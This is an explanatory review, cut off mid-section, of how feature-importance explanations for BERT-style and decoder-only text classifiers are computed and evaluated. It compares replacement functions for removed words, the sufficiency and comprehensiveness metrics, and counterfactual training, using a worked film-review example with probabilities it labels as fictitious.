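# Finding which words mattered to a text classifier: search methods, estimation methods and the choice of baseline inputs

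## What a feature-importance explanation says

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Modern classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a text received a particular label. A feature-importance explanation, one common response to this problem, identifies the words in the input that led the classifier to its prediction, either by ranking every word or by marking a few as important. Developers use such explanations to check that a model relies on the evidence they intended, and a person who receives an unfavorable automated decision might use one to contest it.

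A ten-word review will serve as the example: *The plot is thin but the cast is truly superb.* Suppose a classifier labels it positive with probability 0.92. (That figure and every other probability for this review are fictitious.)

### How a classifier arrives at a probability

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the language model behind most of the classifiers in this literature. The model first splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and pieces of words, so a common word is one token and a rare word becomes several. In the example, each word counts as one token. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds numbers that encode the token's position and text segment. The network's layers mix information between all the tokens, and their output for a special marker at the front of the sequence serves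 as a summary of the whole text. A small final layer converts this summary into one probability per label, here 0.92 for positive and 0.08 for negative. The probability of the predicted label is the model's confidence.

BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from unlabelled text by predicting a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens, most of which are replaced with a special mask token. In fine-tuning, developers adjust all the model's parameters on labelled examples of the task. The mask token never occurs in fine-tuning, a mismatch that Devlin and colleagues pointed out. This matters here because the mask token is an obvious stand-in for a missing word. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), the other model that recurs in this work, keeps BERT's architecture but trains longer on far more text, with a fresh choice of masked tokens each time and a vocabulary of about 50,000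 units.

### What stands in for a missing word

To say that "superb" mattered is to say that the classifier would have responded differently without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, traced this to how people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concluded that a word is important only relative to a second, counterfactual input that has something uninformative in its place. The same idea applies beyond text. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, which defines each method by how it removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it analyses, and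 how it summarises each feature's influence. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) draws on the psychology literature to add a cognitive basis for such methods.

The first of those choices is hard because a language model has no natural input for "no word here". One can delete "superb" and close the gap, replace it with the mask token, set its embedding to zeros, block the other tokens from attending to it, or average over words that a language model predicts for the slot. Suppose that deletion lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.40, while the mask token lowers it to 0.55. The importance score of "superb" is then 0.52 with deletion and 0.37 with the mask token. Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to the input, so someone has to choose which to use.

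The *replacement function* is the rule for what the model receives in place of a removed token. An *ablated input* is an input with some of its tokens removed in this way. A *baseline input* is a reference input meant to carry no information, against which some methods measure the importance of everything in the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose integrated gradients method requires a baseline, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to that baseline. For images they use a black picture. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, though they concede that these do not correspond to any valid text.

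Ablated and baseline inputs can both be unlike the text a classifier was trained on. Nobody would write *The plot is thin but the cast is truly*, for example, and a fine-tuned classifier was probably trained on few sentences like it. Such an input is *out-of-distribution*, which Hase and colleagues take to mean that it does not come from the distribution of data used in training, or in fine-tuning if the model was fine-tuned. In their extreme example, BERT is trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and its judgements are then explained using the mask token. Every ablated input is a lone mask token, and the explanation of every word depends on how the model labels it, but nothing in the fine-tuning data could have taught the model how to do so. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a related worry that altering the important pixels in an image may lower a score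 simply because the network was never trained on such an image.

### Rankings, sets, and two ways to find them

Explanations come in two forms. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) treats an explanation as a list of scores, one for each word's contribution. For Hase and colleagues, the final explanation is a list of ones and zeros, where a one keeps the token in the input and a zero means the replacement function takes it out. Scores are easy to convert into ones and zeros by ranking the tokens and keeping the top ones, up to the *sparsity level*, which is the share of the input's tokens that stays. At 20%, two of the review's ten tokens remain.

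There are also two broad ways to arrive at an explanation. An *estimation method*, such as LIME, gradients or Shapley values, scores each token according to some definition of importance, and the top-scoring tokens become the explanation. A *search method* tries many sets or orderings of tokens, runs the classifier on the resulting ablated inputs, and keeps the candidate that does best on the test that will later be used to evaluate the explanation. This is easy for the short review, since there are only 45 ways to choose two tokens out of ten. The number of candidates grows rapidly with the length of the text, so the amount of computation becomes an issue. It is usually measured in *forward passes*, each of which is one run of the model on one input.

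### Faithfulness and its two standard measures

A good explanation should be faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as accurately reflecting the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A reader of the film review will find "superb" a plausible answer whatever the classifier did with it. If the classifier relied on "cast" instead, perhaps because it appeared mostly in favourable training reviews, that explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. Because an explanation can convince people without being faithful, they want human opinion kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated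 as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs.

Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the model's reasoning, because that reasoning is unknown. They therefore test by erasure, removing the words that the explanation marks as important and measuring how the model's confidence changes. As Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, scoring words one by one in this way assumes that their contributions are independent, and in language they often are not. For example, "truly" strengthens "superb" but would strengthen "dull" just as well, so its effect depends on the word it modifies.

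The two standard erasure measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled from seven existing datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. The two ideas have older roots, which DeYoung and colleagues credit to Zaidan and colleagues and to Yu and colleagues. Let *x* be the complete input and *E* the set of tokens that the explanation marks as important. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for *x*. That label stays fixed, even if the model would choose another one for an ablated input. Then:

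*sufficiency = p(x) − p(only E kept)*

*comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(E removed)*

Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. The sufficiency convention confuses people because the name suggests that higher is better, but the score measures a loss.

One possible explanation is the words "truly" and "superb", with deletion as the replacement function. If the classifier gives *truly superb* a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, which is good because those two words alone nearly reproduce the original confidence. If it gives *The plot is thin but the cast is* 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62, which is also good. A poor explanation is "The" and "plot". If the classifier gives these two words 0.50 on their own and the rest of the review 0.93, sufficiency is 0.42 and comprehensiveness is −0.01. Comprehensiveness is negative because confidence rose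 when the words were removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if those words really were the reason for the prediction.

The two measures can disagree, so papers report both. If the review had ended "truly superb and moving", either adjective alone might have kept the confidence high. The explanation "superb" would then have excellent sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because removing it would leave "moving" in place. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

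### Same names, different arithmetic

Both formulas require a size for *E*, and papers choose it differently. DeYoung and colleagues offer two options. The first sets the size for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked. The second averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and its comprehensiveness average also includes a term for the untouched input.

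Hase and colleagues average over four sparsity levels. For sufficiency the model keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens; for comprehensiveness it keeps 95%, 90%, 80% or 50%. Here are possible values for the review, again with deletion and with fictitious probabilities:

| Tokens in *E* | *p* with only *E* kept | Sufficiency | *p* with *E* removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
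| truly, superb | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| but, cast, is, truly, superb | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Hase and colleagues round the number of kept tokens up, so the 5% and 10% levels both keep one of the ten tokens. Average sufficiency is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.04) / 4 = 0.015. The last term is negative because the five kept words leave out "thin", which counted against a positive label. For comprehensiveness, rounding up keeps all ten tokens at the 95% level, so the first term is zero and the average is (0 + 0.52 + 0.62 + 0.87) / 4, or about 0.50. Hase and colleagues multiply such values by 100 and report them as points.

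Zhou and Shah instead average over every possible length, from no words to all of them. For the ten-word review, this gives eleven terms, including the model's output for an empty text. Their version therefore evaluates a complete ordering of the words, whereas the basic formula, applied once, evaluates a single set. The same ranking of the same review can get different scores under the three schemes, so comparing raw scores across papers means little unless you check which scheme each paper used.

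In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) mark the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, partly for convenience of notation and partly because they think a measure with that name should be higher for better explanations. The explanation "superb" would therefore score −0.04 in their tables instead of 0.04. Comprehensiveness keeps its usual sign. They also derive the limits of both measures, which depend on the classifier's confidence on the complete input. If that confidence is 0.92, both measures, with their usual signs, must lie between −0.08 and 0.92 for any explanation.

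Hase and colleagues write that lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, and their results tables use the same convention. But their formal statement of the optimisation problem reverses both directions, maximising sufficiency and minimising comprehensiveness. Those directions would be correct for the model's confidence on the ablated input, which a search should raise for sufficiency and lower for comprehensiveness. The reversal is therefore most likely a notation error, and the definitions in words are the ones to follow.

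### The recurring datasets

Six datasets appear repeatedly. The lengths below are average token counts for the training documents as Hase and colleagues prepared them, with long texts cut to fit BERT's 512-token limit.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judge the sentiment of a sentence from a film review | positive, negative | 11 |
| SNLI | Decide how one sentence bears on another | entailment, contradiction, neutral | 25 |
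| BoolQ | Answer a question from a Wikipedia passage | yes, no | 122 |
| MultiRC | Check a proposed answer against several sentences of a text | true, false | 327 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against source texts | supported, refuted | 342 |
| Evidence Inference | Find the effect of a treatment in a report of a clinical trial | increase, decrease, no significant effect | 483 |

In BoolQ, MultiRC, FEVER and Evidence Inference, each input combines a document with a query, such as a question or claim. Hase and colleagues never remove tokens from the query, because it specifies the model's task for the document. Their explanations for these four datasets therefore rank only the document's words.

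## Choosing how to remove a word

The importance score of "superb" in the film review depends on the replacement function. It was 0.52 with deletion and 0.37 with the mask token. Hase and colleagues compared these two functions with zero embeddings, blocked attention, and marginalisation, which averages the predictions for words that a language model proposes for the slot. Following one word through the network helps to show why the five functions produce different scores.

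### Five ways to take out "superb"

BERT receives *The plot is thin but the cast is truly superb* as twelve tokens: a marker at the front, the ten words, and a separator at the end. In every layer, each token assigns attention weights to all the tokens in the input. The weights add up to 1, and the token updates its numbers using a weighted average of numbers from all the tokens. The label depends only on the front marker's output, so a word can affect the prediction only if other tokens attend to it.

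| Replacement function | Tokens in the input | Positions of later tokens | What other tokens find in the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 11 | move up by one | there is no slot |
| Mask token | 12 | unchanged | the mask token's learned embedding |
| Zero embedding | 12 | unchanged | position and segment numbers only |
| Blocked attention | 12 | unchanged | nothing, since its weight is zero |
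| Marginalisation | 12 in each version | unchanged | a different substitute word in each version |

Deleting a word moves everything after it one place earlier. Deleting "superb" moves only the separator, because "superb" is the last word. Deleting "thin" instead would also move the six words after it, and the classifier would receive *The plot is but the cast is truly superb*, with no trace of a missing word between "is" and "but".

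The mask token marks where a word is missing, but BERT may still infer something about the word from its neighbours. It learned the token's embedding in pre-training, while predicting hidden words from their context. In the review, "but" and "truly" make a favourable adjective likely, and the network may encode some of that information at the masked position. The prediction can then stay closer to the original than it would if the network had no information about the word.

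Training gives the all-zero embedding no special meaning, though it may seem like a natural way to represent a missing word. BERT still adds position and segment embeddings to it, and the other tokens still attend to the result.

Hase and colleagues introduced a further method, blocking attention. Their *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* describes the procedure, which multiplies the attention weight of each removed token by zero, then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Suppose "cast" gives 0.5 of its attention to "superb", 0.2 to "truly" and 0.3 to everything else. With "superb" blocked, the three weights become 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The only difference from deletion is that the remaining words keep their positions. The calculation is also differentiable, so a method can use gradients to estimate how the prediction would change if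 a word were slightly more or less visible.

Marginalisation takes the most work. A language model proposes words for the slot, the classifier scores each completed sentence, and the results are combined into a weighted average. In Hase and colleagues' version, with *q* for the language model, *p* for the classifier, *e* for the list of kept and removed tokens and *x̃* for a completed sentence, the predicted label is

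*ŷ = arg max over y of ln Σ p(y | x̃) · q(x̃ | x, e)*

where the sum runs over the possible completions. The logarithm does not affect which label wins. Suppose the language model offers only four words for the review. (These figures, like the earlier ones for the review, are fictitious.)

| Word in the slot | Language model's probability | Classifier's confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.93 |
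| good | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| superb | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| awful | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is about 0.83, so the importance of "superb" is 0.92 − 0.83 = 0.09. Deletion gave 0.52.

Nobody can compute the full sum for a real sentence. One slot has 30,000 possible fillers in BERT's vocabulary, and two slots have 900 million combinations. Hase and colleagues therefore draw a sample of completions from a pretrained BERT, or from RoBERTa if the classifier is a RoBERTa model. They tried samples of 10, 25, 50 and 100 on part of the SNLI validation data and found, to their surprise, that 10 worked best, though by a small margin. (In a sample, likely words already turn up more often, so each completion should count equally. The printed formula both draws completions from the language model and weights them by its probabilities. It makes most sense as the full sum that the sample approximates.)

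### Accuracy after random removal

Hase and colleagues wanted to know which replacement function produces inputs that are least out-of-distribution. Nobody can observe this directly, so they removed randomly chosen tokens from each input and used the drop in the classifier's accuracy as a proxy. Every function removes the same tokens, so if accuracy falls further with zeros than with mask tokens, they attribute the difference to the zeros and not to the missing words.

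They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 training examples each from SNLI and SST-2, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. These were standard models, fine-tuned only on complete inputs. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the validation examples, which average 23 to 24 tokens in both datasets. Removing 80% leaves about five tokens in a typical example.

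The mask token and blocked attention did best. The table shows the largest margin by which the better of the two beat the third-best function.

| Classifier | Dataset | Largest lead over third place, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

All four leads are statistically significant (p < 0.001) in a bootstrap test that resampled both the examples and the random seeds. But they are maximum leads, so the typical lead is smaller. For BERT on SNLI, the choice among the top three functions makes little difference.

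The gaps can be larger for lower-ranked options. With BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or blocked attention for explaining a standard model.

The mask token's good result is easy to explain after the fact, because fine-tuning starts from a network that was constantly trained on the token in pre-training. The network has had no such exposure to zero embeddings. It has had some exposure to blocked attention, because developers routinely block attention to the padding that fills out short texts in a batch, but that padding normally comes at the end of a text, while removed words can be anywhere.

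### Why the result for marginalisation is doubtful

Marginalisation was tested with a different procedure, which makes the gap of more than 10 points less decisive than it looks. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues sampled ten random sets of tokens to remove from each example, ran the classifier on all ten ablated inputs, and took the majority prediction. Marginalisation needed too much computation for that, so they used a single random set per example. The supplement gives this detail, but the main paper describes the set of removed tokens as fixed across the functions.

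A majority vote can raise accuracy substantially. Suppose a two-label classifier gets 70% of the ablated copies of every sentence right, with independent errors. Using one copy per sentence gives 70% accuracy, while a vote over ten copies gives about 90% if ties are broken at random. Real copies of the same sentence share words, so their errors are correlated and the benefit is smaller. Voting lowers accuracy on sentences where the classifier gets most copies wrong. Without the individual predictions, we can't tell how much of the published gap comes from the vote.

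Marginalisation averages over ten completions, but all ten have the same words missing. If the random choice removes "superb", "truly" and "but" together, every completion is affected. Drawing more completions would not fix this, which fits the finding that samples of 25, 50 or 100 were no better than 10.

More fundamentally, accuracy measures something different for marginalisation than for the other functions. Suppose the language model fills the gap in the review with "awful". *The plot is thin but the cast is truly awful* is ordinary English, if a little odd after "but", and a good classifier should label it negative. The experiment counts that correct prediction as an error because it still uses the original review's label, which is wrong for the new sentence.

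SNLI is even more exposed to this problem. If the first sentence describes a man asleep on a bench, then "a man is sleeping" follows from it. Replacing "sleeping" with "eating" changes the correct answer from entailment to contradiction. A language model filling in likely words may not preserve the relation between the two sentences, and when 80% of the tokens are missing, it generates most of the completed text. Even a classifier that works well on these familiar-looking sentences would then be expected to have low accuracy, because their meanings have changed and the original labels may no longer be correct.

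So the experiment does not establish that marginalisation produces the most unfamiliar inputs. A fairer test would use the same number of random removals for every function and ask people to relabel the completed sentences. If the classifier agreed with the new labels, its low accuracy against the old ones would not be evidence that the inputs were unfamiliar.

The comparison among the other four functions is much more reliable, because they all had ten removals and a vote, and none of them adds a word with a meaning of its own. It still has two smaller weaknesses. The first is that deletion loses slightly more than the words themselves, because it also discards the information that something is missing and where. The second is that accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes. A replacement function could lower the confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 on every input without changing accuracy,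 even though sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure confidence.

### The case for and against plausible substitutes

Marginalisation addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by replacing the removed word with other plausible words. Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed it for text classifiers in *Interpretation of NLP Models through Input Marginalization*, and Hase and colleagues follow them in using a pretrained BERT to supply the replacements. A classifier fine-tuned on film reviews has been trained on thousands that end in "great" or "good", but none that contain a mask token or a row of zeros. Replacing "superb" with words like these shows how the classifier behaves without it, while keeping each input a complete sentence and close to the training data.

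Marginalisation also has a basis in probability theory. Suppose a reader knows every word of a review except the last and has to estimate the probability that the review is positive. The correct procedure is to consider each word that might come last, estimate the probability for the completed review, and average the estimates, weighting each by how likely its word is. Marginalisation does this, using the language model for the weights and the classifier for the estimates. Deletion and the mask token have no comparable justification. They depend on the classifier responding sensibly to a gap, which fine-tuning did not train it to do.

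Pham and colleagues (2022) argue against the method in *Double Trouble*. One serious weakness is visible in the formula itself. Because the language model's probabilities add up to 1, the importance score for a single word can be rewritten as

*score = Σ q(w) · [confidence with the original word − confidence with w]*

where *w* runs over the proposed words. When *w* is the original word, the difference in brackets is zero. No difference can be larger than 1, so the score can never exceed 1 minus the probability that the language model gives to the original word. If the language model is 95% sure of the original, the score is at most 0.05, however heavily the classifier relies on that word.

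Near-synonyms can also keep the score low. In the review, the language model gives "superb" a probability of only 0.1, so the score's upper limit is 0.9. The actual score is only 0.09, and almost all of it comes from the one completion with "awful". "Great" and "good" add almost nothing because the classifier's output barely changes when they replace "superb". A reader could conclude from the explanation that the adjective hardly mattered, even though deleting it would have reversed the decision.

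Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If one wants to know how much information "superb" adds to the rest of the sentence, a low score is correct, since the rest already suggests praise. But a developer usually wants to know which words the classifier uses. Suppose it has wrongly learned to treat "cast" as a sign of a favourable review. A language model can easily guess "cast" from a sentence about a plot and something superb, so marginalisation would give the word a low score and hide the shortcut. I would count the dependence on predictability as a defect when the goal is to find such shortcuts.

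Marginalisation also has practical drawbacks. It relies on a second model, so changing the language model can change the scores even if the classifier stays the same. It is also slow. Hase and colleagues report that it took more than ten times as long as the other functions. Their accuracy experiment ran for close to 48 hours with marginalisation and at most 12 hours with each of the others, even though the others processed ten times as many random removals.

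### Models without a trained mask token

The mask token performed well because BERT was pre-trained with it, and most newer language models have no equivalent. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so their pre-training never hides a word in the middle of a text. To remove a word from such a model's input, researchers have to choose another filler or use none.

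Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Normalized AOPC*, a study of twelve classifiers. They used the mask token for BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative, DistilBERT, as Hase and colleagues had recommended. Their one GPT-2 classifier, fine-tuned on SNLI, had neither a mask token nor a padding token, so they replaced words with its end-of-sequence token, both in the evaluation and in several of the explanation methods.

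GPT-2's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were unexpectedly similar. This study measures comprehensiveness by removing the most important words first, and sufficiency by removing the least important words first. With a reasonable ranking, confidence should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Edin and colleagues suspect that end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly make the input out-of-distribution, so the output changes even when the replaced words are unimportant. If so, the order of removal would hardly affect the scores.

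That is plausible but unconfirmed. GPT-2 learned this token as a boundary between documents, but a poor ranking would also bring the two scores closer, because a random order gives the same result on average in either direction. Repeating the test with deletion or blocked attention, neither of which needs a filler, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative check in *Jacobian Scopes*, using six decoder-only models, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. Instead of classifying text, the models predicted the last word of either an English passage from the LAMBADA dataset or an English translation from German. The researchers ranked the preceding tokens by importance, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. A more negative score means a larger fall and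 so a better ranking.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with zero vectors. They then repeated the experiment with the embedding of a padding token, leaving the length, the positions and the attention unchanged. LLaMA has a padding token reserved for fine-tuning, and Gemma has an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues say they avoided tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because these can attract a great deal of attention whatever the content. By their own description, however, the padding token they used for Qwen also marks the end of a text.

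They conclude that their main finding survives the change of filler. One of their three new ranking methods, called Scopes, had the best or joint best score in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the order relative to older methods held up on LLaMA and Qwen. Their tables support both statements. The Gemma results, however, are much less reassuring. Here are two of the four Gemma combinations:

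| Ranking method | Gemma-3 1B, English passages: zeros | Same: padding | Gemma-3 4B, translation: zeros | Same: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −0.81 | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Input × gradient | −1.56 | −0.80 | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.64 | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.66 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.48 |
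| Fisher Scope | −1.67 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.46 |

On the larger Gemma model, integrated gradients gives the best ranking when the test replaces removed words with zeros. When the test uses padding instead, integrated gradients ties for the worst of the five methods other than random order, and Temperature Scope moves from last of the five to first. Both tests used the same rankings, so the reversal comes only from the choice of filler.

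On the smaller Gemma model, the differences between methods nearly disappear when tokens are replaced with padding. Replacing random tokens does more than three quarters of the damage that following the best ranking does, compared with a quarter when the replacements are zeros. The padding token seems to disrupt this model so much that it hardly matters which words it replaces. Edin and colleagues suspected the same of the end-of-sequence token in GPT-2.

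Random order is useful here because it repeats the logic of Hase and colleagues' experiment, with the average damage from random removal as a proxy for unfamiliarity. In these newer models, padding did more damage than zeros in ten of the twelve combinations, and both exceptions involved the larger Gemma model. Since zeros were a poor choice for BERT, the evidence does not support a single ranking of fillers for all Transformers.

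Some recent work puts a mask token into large language models anyway. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 50 open models from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It removes a word by substituting a "dedicated" mask token at the embedding level, and claims that this cancels the word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim in the same words for GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models. Both papers come from one research group, so they are not independent support for the claim.

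The claim is hard to judge without knowing which token Qin and colleagues mean. They refer the reader to their Section 5 for the token used in each model, but that section is the paper's conclusion and names no tokens. If the filler is the word "MASK" typed in square brackets, the model would split it into ordinary tokens, a sequence that may have appeared in its training data in web pages about BERT. If it is a new vocabulary entry, its embedding is untrained. If it is an existing special token, such as the one for padding, the Gemma results apply. Each of these would be a different replacement function, and none has the training history that makes the mask token suitable for BERT.

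The accompanying argument does not settle the claim either. Qin and colleagues point out that average or zero values can introduce artificial signals, that blurring an image removes only some of its information, and that token replacement is standard practice for text. These are reasons to look for a good filler, but they don't measure how this filler affects a decoder-only model.

The filler has a large influence on what Qin and colleagues measure. They split a model's output into interactions, which are effects that appear only when certain words occur together. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. If *v* is the model's output score, the interaction between the two words is

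*I = v(only "green" and "hand") − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(no words)*

Here "only" means that the filler replaces all the other words of the sentence. In "He is a green hand", fillers therefore replace "He", "is" and "a" in all four terms. The formula uses the complete sentence in just one interaction, the one among all its words, so if the filler disturbs the model, it affects nearly every part of the calculation.

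Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions add up exactly to the model's output on every masked input. This doesn't show that the masking is sound, because the proof is purely algebraic and works for any function *v*, whatever word is used as the filler. If the filler makes the inputs strange, the interactions describe only the model's behaviour on those strange inputs.

They remove whole words rather than tokens because models split words differently. "Elements", for example, is one token for Qwen3-8B and two for Llama-2-7B. With any replacement function, removing individual tokens can leave half a word behind, which may be enough to guess the rest. Researchers who remove whole words avoid this problem, but they have to decide whether to replace a two-token word with one filler or two.

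### Which replacement to use

For a BERT or RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned in the usual way, the evidence favours the mask token and blocked attention, and shows little difference between them. The mask token is easier to use because it only requires changing the input. Blocked attention requires access to the network's internals, but it avoids any doubt about what a filler means and allows gradient-based searches for important words. It is also the more natural candidate for decoder-only models, which have no trained mask token, although Hase and colleagues' measurements cover only BERT and RoBERTa.

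Deletion has the major advantage of working on any classifier, including a commercial model that accepts only text. Its drawback in Hase and colleagues' experiment was moderate, and much of it disappears if fine-tuning includes ablated inputs. In that case, they recommend deletion alongside the other two.

Zero embeddings are hard to justify for BERT. For decoder-only models, they are a reasonable second filler to test with, as long as the results for removing random words are also reported. If removing random words does nearly as much damage as removing the supposedly important ones, the filler is probably the cause, and the scores are of little use for judging the explanation.

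Marginalisation suits a narrower purpose than its supporters intend. It is the right method for measuring what a word adds to its context, if one has the computing resources for it and names the language model that supplied the substitutes. But it misses predictable words, which is a strong reason to choose another method for finding the words a classifier depends on.

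## Training the classifier to handle missing words

A good replacement function makes ablated inputs more like the texts a standard model was fine-tuned on, but differences remain. Developers can reduce this mismatch by fine-tuning the classifier on both complete texts and texts with missing words. This takes extra training and produces a different classifier, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unfamiliar inputs do.

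### The argument from distribution shift

Later work usually starts from an argument in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018). Machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and an image with missing pixels breaks that assumption. If removing the supposedly important pixels lowers accuracy, the pixels may have carried information, or the network may handle such damaged images badly.

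Hooker and colleagues' evidence came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard image network classified 76.68% of the complete test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network, trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images. Missing information accounts for about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest came from the mismatch between the damaged images and its training data.

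Hase and colleagues accept that a model might respond differently to ablated inputs if it had trained on them, but it would then be a different model. For one fixed classifier, they argue, replacing some features is clearly what changed the prediction.

The reply is sound, but it leaves some ambiguity. Hooker and colleagues' experiment measures how much information the pixels contain, which a second network can help to establish, whereas an explanation of a single prediction concerns only the network that made it. However, masking "superb" in the film review both removes the word and inserts a mask token, and the fall in confidence from 0.92 to 0.55 is their combined effect. A developer who knows that the replacement caused the fall still can't tell how much of it to credit to "superb".

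### Social misalignment

Hase and colleagues base their own objection on an idea from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation *socially misaligned* when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg introduced the term to describe explanations from classifiers that first select some words and then predict a label from them. A reader may assume that the selected words led to the label when in fact the model predicted the label first and selected words to match it.

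People expect a feature importance explanation to show how the model learned to treat words as evidence for or against a label. An explanation meets this expectation if it depends on what the model learned in training. However, a model's response to inputs it never trained on also depends on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and some of the initial weights, and on the model's prior, the tendencies that come from its designers' choices and not from the data. Training examples normally limit these influences, but a standard model is not trained on ablated inputs.

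Hase and colleagues' single-word classifier makes the problem easy to calculate. The importance of a word there is the model's confidence in that word's label minus its confidence in the same label for a lone mask token. Suppose developers fine-tune two copies with different seeds. The copies agree exactly on every word in the dictionary, but copy A labels the mask token positive with probability 0.90 and copy B with probability 0.30. (These figures are fictitious.)

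| Word | Label and confidence in both copies | Importance in copy A | Importance in copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive, 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| pleasant | positive, 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| dull | negative, 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In copy A's explanations, "superb" hardly matters and "pleasant" counts against its own label. In copy B's, both words are important. Yet the two copies make the same predictions on any input made of dictionary words. The differences in the table come entirely from a prediction that the dictionary had no effect on.

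In this example, the mask prediction shifts the scores of all positive words by the same amount, so "superb" still ranks above "pleasant" in both copies. In longer texts, the ranking can also change, because removing different words creates different ablated inputs, and the model may respond arbitrarily to each of them.

### How far the argument holds

Hase and colleagues claim that the model could not have learned its prediction for the mask token from the data, but this is true only of the fine-tuning data. BERT was pre-trained with the mask token, so the network's internal response to it is far from random.

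Pre-training does not remove the problem. It hid only a small share of the tokens in each text, so a mask token with no words around it would have been very unusual, and it never connected the token with a sentiment label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also think a model probably forgets the mask token during ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that their BoolQ model kept some memory of it because the training set had only 7,542 examples. The degree of misalignment therefore varies, and the single-word classifier is close to the worst case.

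The random seed also affects predictions on ordinary texts, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If an unlucky seed leads a classifier to rely on "cast", a developer would want the explanation to reveal it. The seed's influence is a defect only when it comes from inputs that the classifier will never receive in use. No real film review contains a mask token, so an arbitrary response to one can distort the explanation without ever affecting a decision.

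The claim about people's expectations is plausible but isn't based on a survey. By "people", Hase and colleagues mean a typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, and they acknowledge that populations will differ. They leave the question of how the seed and the prior influence explanations to later work. A direct test would be to fine-tune several copies of a classifier with different seeds and compare their explanations of the same texts, both for standard models and for models trained on ablated inputs.

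### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues' remedy, *counterfactual training*, makes ablated inputs part of the fine-tuning data. For each batch of training texts, the procedure is:

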